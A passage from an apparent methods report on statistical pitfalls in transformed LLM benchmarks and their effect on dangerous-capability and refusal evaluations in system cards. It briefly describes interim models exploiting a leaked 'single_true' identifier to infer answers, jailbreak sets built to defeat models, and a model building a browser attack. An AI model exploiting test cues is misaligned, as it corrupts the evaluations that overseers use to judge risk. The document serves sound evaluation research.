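Matching by ability is harder, because a model's ability can differ from one language to another. Dhar and colleagues handled this with *anchor items*, which are assumed to be equally affected by translation. They chose the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages, used them to align the difficulty scales, and tested the rest. The 48.3% of MGSM items that shifted is a share of the tested items, or about 36% of the whole set. The average shift was 1.14 units of log-odds, enough to turn a 50% chance of a correct answer into 24% or 76%.

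These results aren't directly comparable with PISA's, because PISA screens its items in a field trial and uses a different criterion for misfit. The anchors also bring back the earlier limitation, because if a parser misread every French number, the anchors would shift with the other items and the fault would look like French being harder. Memorisation is also a bigger problem with models than with students. If many models have memorised an item in English, it will seem harder in translation even when the translation is perfect.

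Matching models on the wrong ability can produce false alarms. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used DIF analysis on 398 HarmBench items to test whether a model's developer affects its results once models are matched on refusal. They simulated 5,000 sets of results without DIF to see how large a difference chance could produce. When they matched models on one overall refusal score, a handful of items showed larger differences than that and were flagged. Most of these flags disappeared when they matched models separately on direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and copyright requests. Two models with the same overall score can differ a lot on copyright requests, so the flags may have come from combining different tendencies in one score. Real differences between developers remain possible.

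Another weakness is the small number of models. Stewart and colleagues had 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, while PISA's field trial aims for 200 students per item. Successive versions from one developer are also hardly independent test-takers.

The groups must also be defined by something other than the test score. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) split students who took a model-written exam into high-ability and low-ability halves, then compared the halves while adjusting for ability. Because the grouping and the adjustment use the same information, the method can't separate a group difference from an ability difference. For one item, the estimated difference was 76.61 units of log-odds, an odds ratio of roughly 10³³. No exam question differs that much between groups, so the calculation almost certainly failed.

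### Choosing controls

The table matches each artifact with the controls most likely to reveal it.

| Artifact | Control | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variation that looks like an effect | Repeat the items unaltered | Faults that recur in every run |
| Errors added by templates or quality gates | Run the pipeline with no intended change | Errors that arise only in real rewriting |
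| Correct replies marked wrong | Prepared replies, parse rates, lenient rescoring | Unforeseen forms of reply |
| Wrong or inverted key | Automatic key checks, then reading items with their keys | Errors that readers share with the key's author |
| Mistranslation or damaged paraphrase | Second translator or writer, human-made subset, DIF analysis | Shared errors; for DIF, damage that affects all items equally |
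| Wording that favours related models | Items from an unrelated model or from people | Habits common to all the sources |
| Options that give the answer away | Partial-input test, then an edit to the cue alone | Cues that need several parts of the item |
| Layout that looks like an effect of content | All combinations of layout and content | Artifacts of the conversion |
| Different style or topics in generated items | Classifier for source and transformed items | Whether the difference affects scores |
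| Influence of the source language on every translation | Native items | Differences in subject and difficulty |

A team with little money could start with five controls:

1. Check the keys by program and run prepared replies through the scorer. This needs no tested model.
2. Run the source items twice unaltered, and send a small batch of exact copies through the whole pipeline.
3. For multiple choice, run the items once without the questions, using the strongest model available.
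4. Have a person, or failing that an unrelated model, remake a random sample of the transformed items from the source.
5. Read the items whose results differ between versions, together with the models' full replies. Add some items whose results stayed the same, because an item like the ladder question can be broken and still get the expected answer.

If the budget allows only one human task, it should probably be reading the test items. The other controls can show that there is a problem, but someone usually has to read the items to find out what is wrong.

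## Measuring the size of a pipeline effect

A tester who has both the source and transformed versions of the same items can estimate how much the pipeline changed the score. If a model answers 200 items in their original wording and again after rewording, for example, the tester should compare its two results on each item.

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the original | 122 | 18 |
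| Wrong in the original | 8 | 52 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 65%, a net loss of 10 correct answers. The result changes on 26 items, of which 18 go from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right.

### Is the fall more than chance?

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 26 items whose result changed. If the rewording has no effect on average, each of these is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive an exact version of the test from this fact. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 is:

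p = 2 × Σₖ₌₀⁸ C(26, k) ÷ 2²⁶ ≈ 0.08

The two-sided p-value of about 0.08 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Kübler and colleagues test only for losses, which would halve the p-value to 0.04. A pipeline can raise scores as well as lower them, so its testers need the two-sided test, and switching to the one-sided test after seeing scores fall would be cheating.

The size of the effect matters more than the verdict. With *b* items lost, *c* gained and *N* in total, the fall and its standard error are:

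*d* = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *N*

SE = √{[(*b* + *c*) ÷ *N* − *d*²] ÷ *N*}

Here the standard error is 2.5 points, and the 95% interval (*d* ± 1.96 SE) runs from 0.1 to 9.9 points, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a fall of about 10 points. The interval just excludes zero, although the exact test found no significant fall, because the interval relies on a normal approximation. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a real case in which approximate and exact tests disagreed at the 5% level. Two models differed by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, with p = 0.049 by the approximate McNemar test and 0.054 by the exact one. When significance depends on the choice of test, the evidence is weak.

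A tester with only the two totals would have to treat them as scores on unrelated sets of items. The interval would then run from about −4 to 14 points, nearly twice as wide.

### How many items a small effect needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect δ at the 5% level, a tester needs about

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*f* − δ²) ÷ δ²

items, where *f* is the share of items whose result changes. With 13% changing, as in the example, a 3-point effect needs about 1,100 items. A 5-point effect needs 400, so the 200-item test had only about an even chance of detecting one. If only 5% of results changed, 430 items would be enough for the 3-point effect. At the same 13% change rate, MGSM's 250 problems per language could reliably detect only effects of about 6 points or more.

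Some of the 26 results would have changed without any rewording. Kübler and colleagues explain that even at temperature 0, rounding errors can make a reply depend on the hardware or on which other requests the computer is processing. If two runs of the original items differ on 15 results, much of the 26 is noise. This noise adds to both gains and losses, so it doesn't bias the net fall, but it makes the count of changed items a poor estimate of how many items the pipeline damaged.

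Running each version several times and averaging the results for each item reduces the noise. A worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) assumes that a model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. Compared with one answer per item, two answers then cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of items.

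Repeats can help more in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed most of the variation in difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the remaining noise usually came more from the models' varying answers than from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models typically had to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowered this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged repeats lowered it to between 2 and 4. Wang compared models, but the same reasoning applies to comparing two versions of an item. Repeats also help with diagnosis by identifying items worth reading, such as one that a model solves five times out of five in one version and never in the other.

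### Several models, many comparisons

Testing ten models on 200 pairs of items produces 2,000 score differences, but a single mistranslated item can lower all ten models' scores. Treating the 2,000 differences as independent therefore makes the confidence interval too narrow, in the worst case by a factor of about three (√10).

The bootstrap avoids this if the tester resamples whole items. A program draws 200 items at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and takes every model's results on each item it draws. It calculates the average effect, then repeats both steps several thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

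Related items should stay together too. A hard MGSM problem, for example, tends to lower the score in every language. In Miller's results for Anthropic's models, the standard error of the overall MGSM score was 0.86 points when every translation was treated as independent and 1.62 when the translations of each problem were grouped. Broader groups, such as subjects, can matter even more. Kotawala examined two neighbouring models that were 6.6 points apart on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard. Detecting that gap would take 432 independent questions, but about 13,600 after allowing for the gap's concentration in certain subjects. The second figure is rough because it rests on only 14 subjects. In a transformed benchmark, items made from the same template or passage are natural groups.

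Testing many models and languages also produces false alarms. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. At least one of the six comparisons was significant in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%. Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and is never less sensitive. It compares the smallest of *k* p-values with 0.05 ÷ *k*, the next with 0.05 ÷ (*k* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. When Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on MMLU-Pro, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after either correction.

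Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number of items needed. A tester can limit this increase by naming a few main comparisons in advance and treating the rest as exploratory.

### Claiming that there is no effect

A p-value of 0.08 doesn't show that rewording is harmless, since the interval in the example reaches nearly 10 points. Anyone who claims that a pipeline has no effect needs an *equivalence test*. The tester first declares a margin *m*, the largest effect that would not matter, then uses two one-sided tests to check that the effect is above −*m* and below +*m*. This amounts to checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −*m* and +*m*.

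After Chinese back-translation, for example, GPT-4o-mini had 11 losses and 10 gains among 209 items. The 90% interval for the net fall runs from −3.1 to 4.1 points, so the result would pass with a margin of 5 points but fail with a margin of 3.

The number of items needed for an 80% chance of passing, if the true effect is exactly zero, is:

*N* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *f* ÷ *m*²

If 13% of results change, a margin of 3 points requires about 900 items, 2 points about 2,000, and 1 point about 8,000. Even a true effect of half a point increases the number of items needed.

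*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applies this formula to the similar claim that a model stored at lower numerical precision performs as well as the original. None of the 16 published claims Singh audited had declared a margin in advance. Singh also compared 1,707 pairs of results from public records and found that the typical share of changed items was about five times the typical net change. In 145 pairs the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. An equivalence test on the average would miss these changes, so a pipeline can pass the test and still break many items.

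The choice of margin can decide the outcome. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points, and all 12 models tested passed. McNemar's test found significant differences between the languages for four of them, but these differences were at most 4.8 points and so fell within the margin. Whether 10 points is small enough depends on the use, and it would be far too lax for choosing between two models 3 points apart. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale because that is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the typical disagreement between human raters.

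### Where to spend a fixed budget

Items are only one source of uncertainty. A score also depends on the surface form of the prompt, the judge and the run. *Generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing, estimates how much each contributes by trying them in combination. Leaving out interactions, the variance of an average score is:

variance = σ²(items) ÷ *N* + σ²(forms) ÷ *F* + σ²(judges) ÷ *J* + σ²(runs) ÷ (*N* × *F* × *J* × *R*)

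*N*, *F* and *J* are the numbers of items, forms and judges, and *R* is the number of runs per combination. Adding items shrinks the first and last terms but doesn't change the middle two.

Suppose the four variances are 0.14, 0.0004, 0.0009 and 0.04, for scores between 0 and 1, and the tester can afford 1,000 verdicts.

| Items | Forms | Judges | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 points |
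| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.8 points |
| 250 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 points |

With one form and one judge, even a million items would leave a standard error of 3.6 points, which is larger than the one in the last row.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured these shares, including the interactions, on real benchmarks. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular items, while the wording of the judges' prompts contributed almost nothing by itself. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, which needs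 no judge because it has an answer key, about 80% of the variance came from the items. Running each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the same budget on more questions and, once those ran out, more prompts.

This differs from Wang's advice to repeat runs because the two measured different things. Messing estimated a model's score on a large pool of questions, where difficulty varies a lot, so adding a new question improves the estimate more than getting a second answer to an old one. Wang estimated differences between scores on the same questions, where difficulty largely cancels out. A pipeline comparison is closer to Wang's case, particularly when the tester has already transformed every available item.

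The choice of judge also affects the difference between two versions of an item less than it affects each version's score. If a judge is equally strict with both versions, its strictness cancels out in the difference, which fits the results for partly translated requests. Strictness that varies with the language or style of a reply doesn't cancel out, so it is still worth using two judges.

These shares come from small panels and vary between benchmarks, so Messing recommends a pilot study before the main run. The results also depend on which conclusion the tester wants to draw. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out that the judge models can be treated as a random sample or as a fixed set. If the conclusion concerns only the three judges in the study, differences between them no longer add uncertainty about how other judges would rate.

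An average score can also be far more precise than the individual scores behind it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score the same replies 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in single scores came from the judges' randomness. Most of this randomness averages out over hundreds of items, but a change from 8 to 9 on a single item is weak evidence of a real difference.

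### Selection by a noisy score

All these calculations assume that the choice of items didn't depend on chance results, which is often untrue when a pipeline uses quality gates. A gate that selects items using a noisy score can change the difficulty of a test even if every item it keeps is faithful to its source.

The best-documented case comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They gathered candidates from the photo site Flickr and showed each one to at least ten paid online workers, who picked out the images that fitted a label. An image's *selection frequency* is the share of workers who picked it. They then chose new images whose selection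 frequencies matched those of the original test images.

Models scored about 12 points lower on the new images than on the old ones. Memorisation of the old test set was an unlikely cause, because the models ranked almost the same on both sets and the later models lost slightly less accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Results from two other ways of selecting images from the same candidates supported this conclusion. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points on images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and rose by 2.1 points on the most frequently picked images.

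Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explained why matching had failed to prevent this. Ten workers give a rough reading of how recognisable an image is. The original images had already been selected for quality, while the Flickr candidates included many poor ones. A candidate with a high reading was therefore more likely than an original with the same reading to be a mediocre image that had scored well by chance. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme reading to score closer to their group's average when measured again.

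To check this, Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to 40 new workers per image. In the 2019 data, the new images had looked slightly more recognisable than the originals, at 73% against 71%. When remeasured, they looked less recognisable, at 80.7% against 85.2%. Both figures rose, probably because the second study screened its workers. They also repeated the matching with only five of the original readings per image, and the fall in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected with noisier readings.

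They estimated that the mismatch explained 8.1 of the 11.7 points, leaving 3.6 ± 1.5 unexplained. The exact split depends on a statistical model of the true selection frequencies. A simpler correction left 4.6 points unexplained, and using the 40 new readings without correcting for their noise left 5.7. By all three estimates, selection accounts for at least half of the fall.

The same thing can happen with generated test items. Suppose a model solves each item in a human-written test 80% of the time. A generator writes 1,000 faithful new items. The model solves half of them 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. The tester runs the model once on each new item to match the difficulty of the two tests.

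| Result of the one run | Easier items | Harder items | Expected accuracy on a new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 400 | 200 | 66.7% |
| Failed | 100 | 300 | 50.0% |

The tester then draws 80 items at random from the solved group and 20 from the failed group, so the new test seems to match the old one at 80%. On a fresh run, the model's expected accuracy is 0.8 × 66.7 + 0.2 × 50.0, or 63.3%. That is nearly 17 points lower, although no item is faulty and the model hasn't changed. Running every candidate ten times before choosing would separate the two kinds much better and remove most of the drop.

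Remeasurement can mislead in the other direction when items have already passed a screening step. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) notes that if an image from the original set scores low in a new study, that score is probably too low. Similarly, an item that several reviewers have approved is worth rechecking before it is removed over one bad rating.

Testers can avoid most of this bias by choosing items with one set of runs and measuring the effect with another. Pairing isn't enough by itself. If items were chosen for their results in one version, as in the Chinese rewriting experiment, testers need fresh runs of both versions. They also need fresh runs after filtering out items a model can answer from the options alone, as with WMDP-Bio, preferably on a model that wasn't used for the filtering.

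### What to disclose

Readers can check a claim about a pipeline effect only if the report of the evaluation includes the following:

- The version of every translator, rewriting model, template, parser and judge, with dates. Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's replies, and its GSM8K accuracy went from 23.2% to 56.6%.
- The number of items that entered and left each quality gate, by original source category, with the reasons for removal. Overall totals can hide the loss of nearly all the chemical and biological items.
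- Parse rates and the numbers of empty and cut-off replies, for each model and version, with the rule for scoring them. On MMLU, Messing excluded a prompt that forgot to ask for a letter, which left many replies cut off. Marking those replies wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.
- The paired counts, the interval, the number of changes when the source items run again unaltered, and how many comparisons the testers made. A claim of no effect also needs its margin and the date when the testers set it.
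- The result for every item. For hazardous material, testers can publish item numbers and scores without the text.

The one-line paired entry for the 200 reworded items would list 18 that changed from correct to incorrect, 8 that changed from incorrect to correct, and a 5.0-point fall in accuracy (95% interval 0.1 to 9.9; exact p = 0.08). It would also include the 15 changes seen on an unaltered rerun.

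## What distorted scores do to safety decisions

Developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards and whether they can release it. They usually compare the score with a threshold, so an error changes the decision only if it moves the score from one side of the threshold to the other.

Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model scores at least 50% on a biology test and withhold the model if it scores at least 80%. The model would score 54% on a sound version of the test. The table shows what happens if the pipeline shifts that score by 6 points.

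| Decision | Sound test: 54% | Meaning errors: 48% | Leaked cues: 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | Yes | No | Yes |
| Withhold the model | No | No | No |

The downward error removes safeguards from a model that needs them, but doesn't affect the decision whether to withhold it. The upward error changes nothing, and wouldn't even if it were 20 points, because 74% is still between the two lines. For a model with a sound score of 46%, only the upward error changes a decision, because it triggers safeguards the model doesn't need.

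These mistakes have different costs. Unneeded safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate biologists until someone finds the error. Missing safeguards may come to light only after someone has misused the model. A rule-out claim therefore needs a margin for downward errors:

measured score + largest plausible loss from meaning errors + 1.645 × SE < line

With 400 items, a possible loss of 6 points and a line at 50%, the measured score would have to be below about 40%.

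Overestimating a model's dangerous knowledge can also reduce safety, because it can hide a safeguard's effect. A model with no knowledge of biology could score 46% on WMDP-Bio by picking the longest option. A developer who expected a score near 25% might conclude that a working safeguard had failed, and drop it.

### Four biology tests for GPT-6 Astra

A *system card* is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports four tests for the company's High level of biological capability, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. The table gives scores in per cent, first with refusals counted as wrong and then with them counted as right.

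| Test | Answer format | Line | Refusals wrong | Refusals right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Select every true statement | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| ProtocolQA | Short answer, converted from multiple choice | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Tacit knowledge | One of four options | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer from the start | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

On the tacit-knowledge test, whether Astra scores above the line depends on how refusals are counted. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and counting its 16 refusals or evasive answers as correct raises the total to 54. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that rule Astra would score 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the line. OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a conservative upper limit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* describes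 a similar choice, which is to run capability tests at maximum reasoning effort.

ProtocolQA is the only one of the four tests that OpenAI converted from multiple choice to short answers, and the only one on which Astra fell below the line. Each of its 108 questions describes a published laboratory procedure with an error added and asks how to fix it. Without the options, some questions may have several good answers. The card's account of the test gives no multiple-choice score for comparison and mentions no check for ambiguous questions.

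It does report one strong control. Nineteen scientists with PhDs took the short-answer version, and the line is set at their 80th percentile. Comparing models with people on the same converted items cancels out much of the damage that affects both. For example, if the conversion had made ten questions unanswerable for everyone, Astra would score 50% on the other 98 and the line would rise to about 60%, so the model would still be below it.

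The comparison can't cancel out faults that affect only the model, such as a grader that marks down its style of answer. With 108 questions, the margin for chance is about 8 points, which puts Astra's upper limit at 53.3%, just below the 54% line. A fault that lowered Astra's score by one question but left the experts' scores unchanged would be enough to undo a rule-out. The line is also uncertain, since it depends on the top few of 19 people.

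None of this affected the decision, because scores on three tests were above their thresholds and, as a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High. If ProtocolQA had been the only test, the conversion would have mattered a lot.

A different biology test, which OpenAI has now retired, contained a leaked cue. Models had to find the one protein in a group of five that binds to a target, without being told that there was only one. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from an identifier containing "single_true". The cue could have been valuable, because a model that knows there is one right answer can guess it 20% of the time, and the threshold was 30%. But the final model scored 0%. If naming only the right protein earned full credit, 0% is worse than guessing would achieve, so the score may depend partly on how many proteins the model chose to name.

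### What a low score can rule out

A rule-out claim depends on the test being easier than the dangerous task, so that a model that fails the test would also fail the task. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an earlier critique, asks whether even the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA is clearly easier than helping a novice. OpenAI describes its short-answer version as harder and more realistic. A harder test gives better evidence of danger when a model passes, but weaker evidence of safety when it fails, unless the real task has the same added difficulty.

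Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which reviewed eight developers in 2025, raises a problem that no conversion can fix. ProtocolQA's errors are artificial, and someone trying to misuse a published procedure could look up the correct version. According to the review, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the source of the virology questions in the table, is much more informative because it targets practical knowledge that is hard to find in print.

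Epoch AI argues that a poor score on such tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a good score is highly ambiguous because the tests leave out physical skills, access to a laboratory and other real obstacles. But a poor score is reassuring only if the model failed because it lacked the ability. If it refused, misread a damaged question or gave a good answer that the grader rejected, its low score is ambiguous too.

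Still, Epoch AI thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous, though it had not shown that it was. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI similarly stepped up testing of its safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability.

### One virology test in two versions

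The VCT's format makes guessing hard. Each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only for selecting all the true ones and none of the false ones. According to Epoch AI, models find this format harder than either ordinary multiple choice or open answers, so converting a multiple-choice test to short answers does not necessarily make it harder. All-or-nothing scoring also increases the effect of damaged text. If each statement independently had a 2% chance of an error that changed whether it was true, 8% of four-statement questions and 18% of ten-statement questions would have a wrong answer key.

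Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September 2026, compares the company's old implementation of the VCT with one updated to support newer models' reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic concludes that the differences mean little for its risk assessment. That is right for a decision based on its threshold of 0.221, the experts' average, because a shift of 0.04 leaves both models far above it. But the update reversed the order of the two models, so these scores would be a poor basis for deciding which is better at virology.

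### Translated safety tests

In a refusal test, the scoring rule determines whether distorted items make the measured failure rate too high or too low. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it fails on fewer than 10% of harmful requests, but translation has accidentally made 10 of the 100 test requests harmless. The model answers all 10 and gives harmful help with 5 of the other 90, so its failure rate on the intact requests is 5.6%. A judge that looks for harmful content counts 5 failures out of 100, and the model passes. A judge that looks for refusals also counts the 10 harmless answers as failures, which brings the total to 15, and the model fails.

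xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a test of this kind. The company wrote requests for help with serious crimes, translated them across six languages including Arabic and Russian, and had another model grade whether Grok correctly refused. Its main measure is the share of requests that Grok answered, so a harmless answer to a garbled request could make Grok look less safe. A request that translation made *more* obviously criminal could have the opposite effect. The description mentions no check on the translations.

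OpenAI's main safety tests use a multilingual set of conversations, introduced in the GPT-5 card, that OpenAI calls representative of production data. These conversations should be less prone to translation errors if users wrote them in their own languages, but the way they were selected can still bias the scores. OpenAI explains in the Astra card that it built the set around cases that existing models handled badly, so part of a new model's lead over those models may come from the choice of items. OpenAI makes a similar point about its fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It expected earlier GPT models to do worse on these prompts because attacking models had designed them to defeat those models. As a control, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data.

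### Experts, trials and agent tasks

There is a good case that item artifacts matter less than they used to, because many scores are now so far above the safety thresholds that a few points make no difference. Developers also rely more on evidence that doesn't come from question sets. In 2025, by Epoch AI's count, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For Mythos 5.1, the most important risk Anthropic ruled out was that the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a *novel* chemical or biological weapon. It based this mainly on people's experience of working with the model, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and errors that only an expert would notice.

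However, human evaluations also depend on wording, set-up and scoring. Anthropic's less experienced testers found that they needed subject knowledge to phrase questions that drew out useful information. Most of the human testing used an earlier version of the model with its safety training removed, and Anthropic says the weaknesses may be more pronounced in that version. If so, the results are too low, which favours a rule-out.

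The scoring can also be coarse. In one exercise, five teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists'. Anthropic and the group that ran the exercise infer that the model largely closed the gap in expertise. But with five teams, the grading may have been too coarse to detect the gap. A few teams working without the model would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

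An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the threshold, but points out that the conclusion depends on very few people. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. On a scale from 0 to 4, two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. The review also suspects that one automated test understated the model's ability, because the human participants had an estimated 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Small errors matter more as models approach the threshold. Anthropic had already called ruling out the threshold for the preceding model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment" than before.

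Trials in real laboratories would address some of these doubts, but Epoch AI notes that they may overstate a model's help if the task is too simple or the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. Trials may also understate that help if they are much shorter than a real attempt.

The software that agent tasks depend on can also be faulty. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, couldn't accurately trace the vulnerabilities' causes, which limited models' scores. OpenAI also dropped a test of AI research skills, partly because some problems were impossible to solve under test conditions. Both faults lower scores, so they would favour ruling out a dangerous capability.

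Choices about the set-up can also raise scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the result doesn't show how they would perform in public use, where safeguards are active.

In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a web browser, but experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the protections in the released version. OpenAI therefore asked the model to adapt its attack to the released version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.
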